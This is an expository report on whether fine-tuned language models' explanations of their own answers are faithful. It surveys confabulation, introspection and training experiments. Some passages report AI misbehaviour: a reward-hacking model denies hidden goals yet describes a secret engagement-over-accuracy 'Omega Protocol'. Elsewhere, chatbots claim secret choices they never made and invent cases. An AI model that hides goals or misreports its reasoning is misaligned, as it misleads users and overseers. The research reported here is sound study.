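# How fine-tuned language models explain their unusual answers, and whether the reasons they give can be trusted

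## What happens when a fine-tuned model is asked why

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples or rewards, and can make it give answers it would not have given before. Users often ask the model to explain such an answer, and it usually gives a reason. That reason may describe what produced the answer or have little to do with it.

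### From predicting text to giving unusual answers

Developers build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in stages. In pretraining, they train a model to predict how text continues in documents such as books, news articles, code and web forum conversations. Predicting well requires more than memorizing phrases. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model needs a method for long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. What the model learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

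A model at this stage will continue any text, including a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, compares the assistant to a character in a story the model is writing. Developers then adjust the weights, a step called post-training, to make the assistant's lines more helpful and accurate and less harmful. Companies and research groups can later fine-tune the finished assistant again on their own examples.

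The phrase "base model" is used in two ways. Marks and colleagues use it for a model that has only been pretrained. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) uses "base" for GPT-4.1, an assistant that OpenAI had already post-trained, because the study's fine-tuned models started from it. This report uses *pretrained model* for a model that has only learned to predict text, and *original model* for a model as it was just before the fine-tuning in question. An original model may already be a fluent assistant that readily explains its answers.

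Fine-tuning can change a model's answers on subjects far from those in its training examples. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on archaic bird names. The model then answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in the 19th century. For example, it answered that the United States has 38 states, which was correct between 1876 and 1889. Marks and colleagues suggest that training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, and people who used those names mostly lived in the 19th century. They are unsure how complete this explanation is.

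The bird names are one example among many. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for small fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour elsewhere. They collected 6,575 of them across eight behaviours, including a 19th-century persona. When 21 machine learning researchers read a sample of the datasets and guessed the effect, they were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guessing. Many of the effects were modest, and some did not return when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. Even so, it seems that people will often be unable to explain a strange answer by reading the training data, so asking the model is the obvious next thing to try.

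### What the question "why?" sets off

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the whole conversation so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process until the reply is complete. When a user then asks "why?", the model runs the same process, with the same weights, on a text that contains the first question, the answer and the follow-up. The model has no log of how it produced the earlier answer.

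Anthropic describes its standard interface to Claude as stateless in its developer documentation, meaning that the developer sends the whole conversation with each request. The developer can therefore write the assistant's earlier turns instead of using Claude's own. A *prefill* is text that an experimenter puts in the model's turn as if the model had written it. Experimenters can use one to ask a model about a choice it never made, much as psychologists do with people in choice blindness studies.

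AI Weirdness' *chatgpt will apologize for anything* gives a comic example. The blogger told ChatGPT that, in a conversation the month before, it had urged a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive. No such conversation had taken place. The post criticizes people, including some journalists, who ask a chatbot why it did something and treat the reply as testimony.

A model that reasons before answering may also have no access to that reasoning when it is later asked why it gave an answer. In an example in OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the questions and answers carry over from one step to the next, but the reasoning does not.

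### Four replies about a flat

Suppose a lettings website fine-tunes an assistant on 2,000 pairs of flats. Each training example gives the rent, floor area, street and ceiling height of two flats, followed by the answer "Flat A" or "Flat B" with no explanation. The answer is always the flat with the lower ceilings, and the other details vary at random. This training makes the model more likely to choose the flat with the lower ceilings, but it doesn't determine what the model will write if someone asks about that choice.

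A user now describes two flats of the same size and rent. Flat A, on Mill Road, has ceilings of 2.7 metres, and Flat B, on Alder Lane, has ceilings of 2.2 metres. The model picks Flat B. Swapping the ceiling heights would reverse the choice but swapping the streets would not, so in this example the ceiling heights caused the choice. The user asks why, and the model might give any of these replies.

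| Invented reply | Does it fit the choice of Flat B? | Does it name the cause? | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat B has lower ceilings. | Yes, if odd | Yes | Faithful explanation |
| Flat B is on a quieter street. | Yes | No | Confabulation |
| Flat B has higher ceilings. | No, the listing contradicts it | Right feature, wrong direction | Incoherent explanation |
| Alder Lane comes before Mill Road in the alphabet. | No, though it is true | No | Non-entailment |

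A *faithful explanation* names what produced the answer, even if that isn't a good reason. Low ceilings are a poor selling point, but they are the true reason for this choice. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems or how well it matches human reasoning. The quiet street is a much more plausible explanation than the low ceilings.

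A faithful explanation also doesn't have to mention the training. The model can faithfully say it chose Flat B over Flat A because of ceiling height, without mentioning the 2,000 examples that gave it a preference about ceilings. The training is harder to leave out for the bird-names model, because a question about the number of states doesn't mention birds or the 19th century.

*Confabulation* is giving a false reason or premise as if it were true, with no sign of an intent to deceive. The reply about the quiet street could be false in two ways. Alder Lane might be a bus route, an error anyone with a map can catch. Or Alder Lane might really be quieter, and everything the model said about the flats true, but that was not why it made its choice.

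Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, sort faulty reasoning with two tests: whether all the premises are true, and whether the conclusion follows from them. If a premise is false but the conclusion follows, they call it *confabulation*. In one case, they altered a model's internal activations to push it towards answering that a sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible, and the model's reasoning then included the false premise that Messi is a basketball player. If the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow, they call it *non-entailment*, as in the alphabet reply. These tests suit their study because the researchers had pushed the models into wrong answers, which sound reasoning could not have reached. The tests are not enough for the flats, because the claim that a street is quieter can pass both of them even though it did not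 cause the answer.

An *incoherent explanation* contradicts the answer or itself, has no bearing on the answer, or is impossible to follow. The categories overlap. The reply about higher ceilings rests on a false premise, so the tests of Cox and colleagues might well class it as confabulation, but a reader with the listing can see that it supports Flat A. The alphabet reply is both irrelevant and a non-entailment. Other non-entailments are easier to miss. For example, the claim that Flat B is five minutes from the station is true and relevant, but it is no reason to prefer Flat B if Flat A is just as close.

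One reply is also only one sample. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the lettings model might mention the ceilings one time and the quiet street the next. Graham and colleagues asked each of their models 175 questions, 20 times each, and had another model sort the replies into incompatible positions. GPT-4.1 took the same position every time it was asked to describe itself, while a version fine-tuned on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. That version had also lost 16 points on a test of school mathematics, so general damage may explain part of the result. However, other fine-tuned models in the study contradicted themselves with no such loss.

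### Being wrong without lying

None of these terms implies lying, which requires an intent to mislead. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, traces confabulation to neuropsychology, where patients with certain brain lesions give confident but false accounts of their own behaviour and sincerely believe them. Chacón Sartori claims only that language models are structurally similar, in that they respond to a request for an explanation with probable text, whether or not it matches the causes it describes.

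A model might still lie about its reasons, and its wording alone will not always show whether it is lying. Graham and colleagues asked a model trained to exploit scoring rules whether it had goals its developers had not intended. In one reply, it denied having hidden goals, then described a secret "Omega Protocol" for putting user engagement ahead of accuracy. They classified this as rationalization but added that active deception might be a better interpretation. They could only speculate because they had not analyzed the model's internals.

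When a model gives a true reason for its answer, we can still ask how it arrived at that reason. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. When Google's Gemini was asked how it had written a poem about elephants, its answer included the claim that it "read the poem aloud several times". They attribute this to imitation of human writers. They do accept a more modest case as introspection, in which Gemini correctly estimated that its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choice is, was low. It based the estimate on its own text, which the setting had shaped.

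*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a similar inference, in which a model may conclude from its own odd replies earlier in a conversation that someone has persuaded it to bypass its safeguards. An outsider with the transcript could draw the same conclusion. After choosing low-ceilinged flats ten times, the lettings model could likewise reread the conversation and describe the pattern, and its explanation would be faithful without any special access to its own workings.

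Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that self-explanations reflect real introspection, because the same process produces both the explanations and the predictions, and it has no separate information about itself. This argument is a reason for caution, but it probably doesn't prove them right. The weights that make a model favour low ceilings also produce its explanation, so the preference could in principle shape the explanation as well as the answer, though only experiments can show whether it does.

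### Explanations before and after the answer

When a model is asked why it gave an answer, its reply is an *after-the-fact explanation*. The reply comes after the answer, so it cannot have produced that answer. A *chain of thought* is reasoning that the model writes before its final answer. Because each new token depends on the ones before it, a chain of thought can influence the answer and may be part of its cause.

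Reasoning written before an answer may not be what produced it. Cox and colleagues tried to predict five small assistant models' final answers from their internal activations just before they began writing their reasoning. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On most tasks the score was above 0.9. On logical deduction, where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. In many cases, then, the answer was largely settled before the model wrote any reasoning.

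### Fit and cause

An explanation can be coherent and still be wrong about causes. Chacón Sartori measured how often this happened in two technical tasks. When a model chose settings to make programs run faster, its changes helped 72% of the time, but the mechanism it gave matched the measurements only 41% of the time. When it tuned the training of neural networks, its changes helped 60% of the time and its explanations matched the measurements 90% of the time. All the explanations read as equally coherent. Two tasks are limited evidence, and the explanations were about computers and training runs rather than the model's own motives, but a model's explanation of its own choice can also be coherent and wrong.

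We can therefore ask whether a fine-tuned model's reason fits its answer and whether it names the cause of that answer. A reader can often judge the fit from the conversation alone. To check the cause, someone has to change the ceiling heights, go back to the training data or look inside the model.

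## Why training can separate an answer from its reasons

The lettings website trained its model only on choices, so the reasons it gives for them depend on side effects of the training. Researchers disagree about what those side effects are, and so predict very different explanations from the model.

### One factor that training sets and one that it doesn't

When a model answers a question and then gives a reason, the probability of the two together is a product:

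p(answer, reason | question) = p(answer | question) × p(reason | answer, question)

The first factor is the chance that the model gives this answer. The second is the chance that it gives this reason once the question and the answer are in the text. The equation is a basic rule of probability, so it holds for any model.

Fine-tuning on answers alone adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. The training examples contain no reasons, so nothing in them rewards or penalizes the reasons the model gives. However, the model produces both answers and reasons with the same weights, so training on answers can also change the reasons. The training objective doesn't determine how much they change, or in what direction.

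Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose that, over many pairs of flats with different rents, the original model picks the flat with the lower ceilings 10% of the time. When it does, it cites price in 60% of its explanations, light in 30% and the ceilings in 10%. Training then raises the low-ceiling choices to 95%. If the split between reasons survives, all replies divide up like this:

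| Reply | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Low ceilings chosen, price given as the reason | 6% | 57% |
| Low ceilings chosen, light given as the reason | 3% | 28.5% |
| Low ceilings chosen, ceilings given as the reason | 1% | 9.5% |
| High ceilings chosen | 90% | 5% |

After training, only 9.5% of all replies name the real cause. The other explanations for choosing low-ceilinged flats may have been true before. The original model may have picked these flats mostly when they were cheaper, so "it's cheaper" would often have been a faithful explanation. Training changed why the model picks them but not how it explains the choice, so the same explanation became a confabulation.

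In one idealized case, the second factor does not change. Developers who use reinforcement learning score a model's replies instead of writing them, and often add a penalty for drifting from the original model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best possible model under this scheme is the original model with the probability of each reply x multiplied by exp(r(x)/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The reward is r(x), and β is the strength of the penalty.

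Now suppose that each reply is a choice followed by a reason, and that the reward depends only on the choice. The formula then multiplies all the replies that choose low ceilings by the same number, whether they cite price, ceilings or anything else. Going from 10% to 95% means raising the odds from 1:9 to 19:1, a factor of 171, but the split among reasons stays at exactly 60, 30 and 10. The paper does not draw this conclusion about explanations, but it follows directly from the formula.

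Actual training only approximates this ideal, and some developers use no penalty. Training on written examples has no such guarantee. If the model writes its reasoning before the answer, rewarding the answer also favours whatever reasoning tends to lead to it.

There is a little evidence that the second factor can stay nearly unchanged in practice. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on correct answers to classification tasks with models trained on explanations. Training on the answers often raised faithfulness scores by less than 0.01 or lowered them. This evidence is weak because training on correct answers to ordinary tasks doesn't make a model behave oddly, and an average score can stay the same while the model's reasons change.

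### How the reasons could move with the answers

Marks and colleagues discuss a view they call "fine-tuning = conditioning", which implies that the reasons should change a great deal. On this view, a pretrained model implicitly weighs many hypotheses about who is writing the text. Training on an answer strengthens the hypotheses that predicted it and weakens the others, much as evidence does in Bayesian reasoning.

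The same flats give a very different result if training works this way. Suppose the original model treats its assistant as one of two characters. One, with a weight of 99%, is an ordinary letting agent who picks the lower ceilings one time in eleven and cites price or light. The other, with a weight of 1%, is a lover of snug rooms who always picks the lower ceilings and gives them as the reason. Together they reproduce the starting figures, in which the model picks the lower ceilings 10% of the time and cites the ceilings in a tenth of those cases.

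Each training example multiplies the odds of the character who loves snug rooms by eleven, so after two examples that character is the more likely one. When the model picks low ceilings 95% of the time, 94.5% of all replies name the ceilings as the reason. The two accounts start from identical behaviour and end with identical choices, so the choices alone can't distinguish them, but one predicts that 9.5% of replies will name the real cause and the other predicts 94.5%.

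Something like the second account does seem to happen inside some models. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 12B to consistently choose either risky or safe options, without labelling the options as risky or safe. They trained only a small add-on to a single layer, then looked at what it added to the model's activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The additions all lay along nearly the same line, so the add-on did much the same thing to any text. For the model trained to choose safe options, the words closest to that direction included "cautious" and "lowering", but also "clarinet".

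Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a representation of the concept that it used for many purposes, and that training pushed the model towards it. This could change the answers and the reasons together.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended the finding to models trained to write insecure code and to manipulate a partner into saying a particular word. Adding one vector to the activations was again enough to reproduce nearly all of a model's descriptions of its new tendency. The vectors for risk-taking and insecure code were almost unrelated, and removing one from the other made little difference, so training doesn't appear to switch on a general ability to describe oneself. It is also unclear how much can be learned about explanations from these descriptions, because many of the questions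 called for a one-word answer, such as "risk" or "safety". A vector that pushes the model towards the concept of risk could produce that word without enabling the model to explain why it made a particular choice.

Training that changes a model's behavior also does not always change its self-description to match. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger was present. The model followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples, but it did worse than the original model on questions about whether it had such a trigger. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the conditioning view somewhat too strong. They mention research in which small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch, which is hard to describe as choosing between characters the model already knew.

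### Traits and habits

The models in the blog post *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* learned small games and puzzles and mostly invented wrong reasons for their moves, while other fine-tuned models have described their new tendencies correctly. A commenter on the post guesses that the difference may depend on whether a model learns a rule as a trait of its assistant character or as a "simple pattern-matching instinct" of the kind it has from pretraining. If the rule is an instinct, the assistant character would be like someone who picks at random and happens to follow the rule every time.

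Which of these a model learns would depend on the people in its training text. Risk-seekers are common, so a model trained on risky choices can easily become one and describe itself that way. One of the puzzles in the post required the model to turn symbols into numbers and subtract them, which the instructions didn't mention. Hardly anyone in the training text would know to do that when shown a made-up table game.

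A taste for low ceilings falls somewhere in between, since some people do like snug rooms. If the website had always picked the flat whose street name has an even number of letters, almost no character would fit those choices. In that case, if the commenter's idea is right, the model could learn to choose just as reliably but would give a false explanation. The commenter calls the idea "a very rough intuition", and so far it is more useful for sorting existing results than for predicting new ones. Researchers could test it by training models on several equally learnable rules, only some of which match a familiar human trait.

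The wording of the training examples should also matter. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which a model trained on insecure code became broadly hostile, while a model trained on the same code did not if the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. They reason that writing bad code on request suggests obedience rather than malice. Similarly, if every lettings example had begun with a customer asking for low ceilings, the examples would have been little evidence of a strange preference.

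Training may also damage the model's ability to explain things. The blog post reports this in chess, where longer training left models worse at giving any coherent justification for a move. The problem was worst when the training data included no ordinary assistant conversations.

Applied to the lettings model, the accounts make different predictions:

| Effect of training | Reply to "Why Flat B?" | What else to look for |
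|---|---|---|
| Old reasons survive beside the new choices | Mostly price or light | The original model gives the same reasons if an experimenter prefills "Flat B" as its choice |
| The assistant becomes a different character | Low ceilings, or a taste that goes with them | Related tastes in other conversations, such as advice on furniture |
| The model learns a habit its character cannot name | A plausible guess | True reasons for rules that fit a familiar trait, false ones for arbitrary rules |
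| Training damages the ability to explain | A contradictory or garbled reply | Poor explanations of ordinary answers too |

More than one of these could be true of the same model. A habit without words and surviving old reasons would be particularly hard to tell apart, because a model that hasn't learned a new explanation for a choice would probably repeat its old one.

### Sarkar's case against self-explanation

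Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, makes a more general argument that applies to any language model, fine-tuned or not. When asked "why?", the model generates its reply in another run, without inspecting the process that led to its earlier output. A real explanation of that process would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations involved. If the model cannot draw on that information while it writes, its explanation cannot reflect it, even inaccurately. Sarkar argues that asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help, because the explanation is still not based on the process.

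Sarkar calls these texts *exoplanations* because they stand outside the output they appear to explain. As an example of the harm they can do, Sarkar cites the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT said it was. Sarkar would like chatbots to begin such replies with a disclaimer, then offer arguments for and against the output to support critical thinking.

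The argument sets a demanding standard. Sarkar acknowledges that people rarely mention neurons when they explain what they did, and that their explanations are still useful. Likewise, "Flat B has lower ceilings" is faithful even though it doesn't mention weights or activations.

The more important weakness is that Sarkar's conclusion depends on the model having no access to information about how it produced its answer, and current models have some access.

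### What the model can read from its earlier processing

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new set of activations. An operation called attention lets each layer, at a later token, use the activations that the same layer received at earlier tokens. When a model explains why it chose Flat B, it can therefore use intermediate results from the point where it was about to name a flat, as well as the words "Flat B". If the software discards those results between turns, the model can reproduce them by applying the same weights to the same text. The model loses only the reasoning that the software has removed from the conversation.

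These intermediate results are numbers that the model may or may not use, and none is marked as the reason for a choice. If a decision takes shape only in the last few layers, the model can access it at later tokens only in those layers, which leaves little processing to turn it into words. Ordinary training also does little to reward the model for reading these results accurately, because a plausible human reason will usually get as much approval as a true one.

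In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a model can use its stored activations. While Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an openly available model, processed the first turn of a conversation, they added a vector for a concept, such as love or bread, to its middle layers. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The text of the conversation was the same with or without the injection, so the model could detect it only from the stored activations.

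By default, the model almost always denied that there had been an injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might read its earlier activations, these probabilities rose to 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. Even when the model denied an injection that had occurred, its activations a few layers before the output pointed strongly towards "yes", but the last two or three layers weakened that signal.

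Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could often tell from the model's late layers which of nine concepts they had injected. With their best prompt, this worked 99.9% of the time for "programming" but never for "cats" or "bread".

The result is good evidence that access is possible, but it does not show that models use that access well. The explanatory document made a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, less accurate. Injections also shifted Qwen's answers to some unrelated questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, and in several conditions those answers shifted more than its answers about injection did. A strong injection may also be easier for a model to detect than the ordinary processing behind a choice of flat.

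*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment that comes closer to the question of reasons. The experimenters showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but prefilled a random word as its reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude usually said it was an accident. When the experimenters repeated this while injecting the concept of the prefilled word into the activations for the original sentence, Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own. Injecting the concept after the prefilled word did not have this effect, so the model seems to have been checking the word against something like an earlier plan.

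When Claude accepted the word, however, it also made up a story about why the word had come to mind, when the true cause was the injection. So a model can consult its earlier activations to judge whether an answer was its own and still make up a false reason for it. Pretrained models in the same study reported injected concepts no more often when a concept had been injected than when none had. A model's access to its earlier activations may therefore depend on post-training, in which case further fine-tuning could strengthen or weaken it.

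### When there is no reason to find

Sometimes better access would not help, because the thing the user asks about never existed. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot told to think of an object keeps its answers consistent with one another but doesn't settle on an object, so many may still fit by the end. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different one. The paper adds that this is easy to fix, for example by having the chatbot write its object down in text the player can't see.

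Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested the idea on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Shkolnikov gave each model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". A model's internal state depends on the text so far, which was identical in every run, so any secret choice would have been the same each time. But when Shkolnikov asked which option the model had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten.

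The models reliably reported a choice that was already in the conversation. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, they put about 99.9% of their answer probability on 8. When Shkolnikov let a model pick an option at random and left that pick in the conversation, the model repeated it about 99% of the time. If the prompt also supplied a reason for the choice, such as 8 being an even number, the models repeated that reason. Otherwise they produced an explanation to fit whichever option had been picked. Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice or reason as proof that it existed earlier.

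Users meet the same problem in ordinary products. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) reports a very small sample of five games of Bulls and Cows, all on one account, in which a player tries to guess a secret number from scored attempts. ChatGPT claimed to have a number in all five. When asked to reveal it at the end, it made one up in four games and said it had forgotten in the other. In a game of Hangman described in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), GPT-5.1 said it had a five-letter word in mind and ruled out the letter A. When the user pressed it to be honest, it replied that there was no word and that its earlier claim had been role-play.

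The lettings model would be in this situation whenever two flats had ceilings of the same height. Its training gives it no preference between them, and it might give each a 50% probability. The software then draws Flat B at random. Before the draw, the model is in the same state as in the runs where the software draws Flat A. If the user asks why it chose Flat B, the model may well mention the quieter street. The street could help explain why Flat B had a 50% chance, but nothing in the model explains why the software drew Flat B rather than Flat A.

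## Models trained on answers alone and then asked for reasons

The lettings model has a reason for choosing one flat over another only when their ceilings differ in height. Researchers can test whether a model that has such a reason can state it. They pick a rule, train a model on answers that follow the rule but include no explanations, and then ask the model what it is doing. Because they picked the rule, they know what a true reply would be.

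*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a 2026 blog post by Emil Ryd and colleagues, reports a direct test of this kind. They trained two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on four tasks. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

### Four tasks

| Task | What the model has to produce | What a true explanation would mention |
|---|---|---|
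| Increased Sort | A list of 4 to 8 numbers between 1 and 100, put in order | Smallest to largest |
| Subtracted Table Lookup | A colour for a pair of Greek letters | Subtracting one number from another |
| Hot Square Capture | The best move in a small board game | Which squares a piece can capture from |
| Chess | The first move of a puzzle's solution | Hard to say, since nobody knows how the model finds it |

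Ryd and colleagues invented the game Hot Square Capture, so it could not have been in the models' pretraining data. Each player has one piece on a 4×4 board and moves it one square at a time, never diagonally. A player wins by capturing the other piece, but can capture only from a "hot" square. Half the squares are hot, in a checkerboard pattern. The researchers computed the best moves for all 480 positions.

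After training, the researchers asked the model for explanations in two ways. Right after a move, they asked it to justify the move and describe how the board had changed. In a separate conversation, they asked it for the rules, so that it could not work them out from its earlier answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given the real rules, graded the replies. For chess, they asked only for justifications.

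### Made-up rules and missing words

Accuracy rose on all four tasks, but the explanations for chess and Hot Square Capture did not improve. Ryd and colleagues found that the models typically invented reasons that contradicted the real rules. In one reply about Hot Square Capture, the model wrote that a legal move had to end on "an empty piece", with a hot square between the two players' pieces. In the real game, hot squares matter only for captures. The model could have taken the phrase "hot square" from the game's name and written this rule without having learned anything about how to play.

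The chess results are harder to interpret. Llama's justifications were wrong and only partly readable, and they referred to pieces only by squares such as "c2", as the training data did. gpt-oss-20b gradually lost the ability to write clearly about chess. After long training, the models tended to answer any question about chess with just a move, even when the training data included ordinary assistant conversations.

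A model trained on answers alone might fail to explain them because it has no access to its reasons, or because it has lost the ability to put them into words. Ryd and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. One way to find out would be to ask the fine-tuned model about a famous game or somebody else's move. If it could explain those moves but not its own, it would more likely lack access to its reasons.

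Even with better-preserved chess models, a grader could check whether a justification describes the board correctly, but not whether it describes what led the model to the move. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, approached this problem by testing whether the chosen move could be recovered from the explanation. The move was easy to recover on 200 endgame puzzles, largely because the explanations gave it away. With those hints removed, the explanations added only a little to what could be recovered from the board alone.

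In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built a model with 4 billion parameters, half as many as Llama 3.1 8B, that plays at the level of a typical grandmaster and explains its plans. But they trained it on explanations as well as moves, while Ryd and colleagues left out the explanations.

### Why success at sorting proves little

Both of Ryd's models could usually explain the sorting task. This is weak evidence that they knew what they were doing, because the sorted list was already in the conversation when the researchers asked for a justification. Anyone who saw 4, 17, 52, 88 would give the same explanation. The models could also give the rule in a fresh conversation, but most people would first guess increasing order for a task that involves sorting numbers.

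Ryd and colleagues cite one sorting explanation as an example of unreliability, but it may deserve more credit. The model said it ordered the elements by "string-length and then alphabetically". That procedure sorts whole numbers correctly, putting 7 before 12 because 7 has fewer digits, and 12 before 35 because 1 comes before 3. The explanation is odd, but it correctly predicts the answer for every list in the training range. Whether it is faithful depends on how the model sorts numbers internally, which this experiment did not examine.

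The researchers also tried a version of the lookup task that used addition. After training, the model often stated the addition rule correctly, but they found that it had guessed addition about as often before any training, which showed how much guessing can contribute to correct answers.

### The subtraction task

Subtraction makes a better test. Suppose the first table assigns 11 to α and 4 to β, and the second assigns 7 to green and 15 to red. When the prompt contains α and β, the model should answer "green", because 11 − 4 = 7. The model has to discover the subtraction from the training examples. Memorizing colours would not help, because each example has new random tables.

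In chess, a model that can't explain a good move may have found it in a way that doesn't correspond to any human explanation. In the lookup task, however, a model could hardly keep naming the right colour for new tables without working out the difference between the two numbers. An explanation that leaves out the subtraction therefore almost certainly leaves out something the model did.

Subtraction is a less obvious guess than addition, and this can distort a comparison between models trained on each. Suppose the original model, asked to guess the rule, answers "add the numbers" 40% of the time and "subtract them" 5% of the time. One copy is then trained on addition and another on subtraction, and neither learns anything it can put into words. The addition copy will still appear to know its rule 40% of the time, while the subtraction copy will score only 5%, which is much closer to the truth.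 In both cases, the useful measure is the change from the original model's score, which a study can't calculate if it tests only the trained model.

Overall, Ryd and colleagues conclude that models trained without written reasoning could not give a correct reason for their answers, apart from a doubtful success at sorting. But their description of the results concentrates on chess and Hot Square Capture and does not discuss the subtraction task separately. This is unfortunate, because a failure at subtraction would be the hardest to explain away.

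### Letting the models reason first

One objection is that the models never had a chance to practise putting the game into words, so Ryd and colleagues trained both models on Hot Square Capture again, this time with reinforcement learning. The models could write any reasoning before giving a move, but only the move affected the reward. The researchers expected this to produce clear reasoning about the game and clear justifications.

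Both models learned to play Hot Square Capture, but neither learned to state the rules or justify its moves correctly. Before training, both had replied that they did not know the rules. After training, Llama gave incorrect rules, while gpt-oss-20b still replied that it did not know them. gpt-oss-20b's reply is probably better for users, because it gives them no explanation rather than a false one.

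A commenter on the post found this result unsurprising, because a model that writes "I know the rules" earns no more reward than one that doesn't. If a model can find the move without its written reasoning, stating the rules correctly does little to help it.

Ryd and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that the models learned the game too narrowly to use their knowledge in a different context. They saw signs of this elsewhere, for example in models that had learned to sort lists but were notably worse at inserting a new number into a sorted list. Hot Square Capture seems especially open to this problem. It has only 480 positions, so a model could learn to play well by memorizing the best move in each, and so have no knowledge of the capture rule to report. A wrong statement of the rules would still be a confabulation, but it would not show that the model had failed to describe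 its own reasoning.

For this reason, the experiments are better evidence about what users should expect than about what models can access. Someone who asks such a model for its rules will probably get false ones. Only the lookup task comes close to showing whether the true rules are somewhere in the model.

Another commenter objected that the study had tested two small models with no training in reasoning. Ryd replied that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and was about half a year old at the time, and the commenter then found the results more surprising. The objection about size still holds, since both models are much smaller than the assistants most people use. Ryd also liked the idea of a different test, in which the trained model writes down a set of rules and an untrained copy tries to play by them. This would test whether the rules work in practice instead of relying on a grader's opinion,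 although a model that can't state any rules at the start might be hard to train this way.

### An earlier failure with GPT-3

Researchers had seen a similar gap in older models. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024), Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans had GPT-3, a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters, label strings of five words or digits "True" or "False" according to a simple rule, such as whether the string contained the word "lizard". They did most of the work by June 2023.

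Their design differs from Ryd's. Each prompt contained 32 labelled strings followed by a new one, and the rule changed from prompt to prompt, so fine-tuning taught GPT-3 to pick up a rule from the examples in the prompt instead of learning one fixed rule. When the researchers asked for the rule in words, the model could still see labelled examples.

The researchers also checked which rule the model was following. A model that labels ordinary strings correctly might be using a slightly different rule, such as one that also accepts "LIZARD" or a misspelling. They therefore tested it on strings altered in 15 ways, including changes of case, extra spaces and synonyms, and trained it further on some of these. They counted an explanation as faithful if it accurately described the model's behaviour on both ordinary and altered strings. This standard is easier to apply than one about internal causes,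 but it can't distinguish two rules that always give the same labels.

After this training, GPT-3 labelled more than 90% of strings correctly for ten types of rule, whether or not the strings had been altered. When asked to state the rule in its own words, it was right 0% of the time for all ten types.

The researchers then trained the model on correct explanations for nine types of rule and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each type. It still scored zero on seven of the ten, and more than 15% on only one. Its mistakes were often close to the truth, because it had usually found the word that mattered but not what the rule required of that word. For the rule that a string must contain "broke", it answered that "broke" was in position 4 and was not capitalized. For the rule that a string must end with "sharp", it answered that the string contained "sharp" and a noun.

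An easier version of the test gave the model a choice between the correct rule and a wrong one. Before any training on explanations, the model beat chance on six of the ten types of rule. But it chose correctly only 8% of the time for rules of the form "does not start with" a given word, and 17% for "does not contain". Scores so far below 50% can't come from random guessing, and they suggest that some feature of the options led the model to choose the wrong one. Sherburn and colleagues also raise the concern that high scores may come from the model simply picking the option that most resembles the examples.

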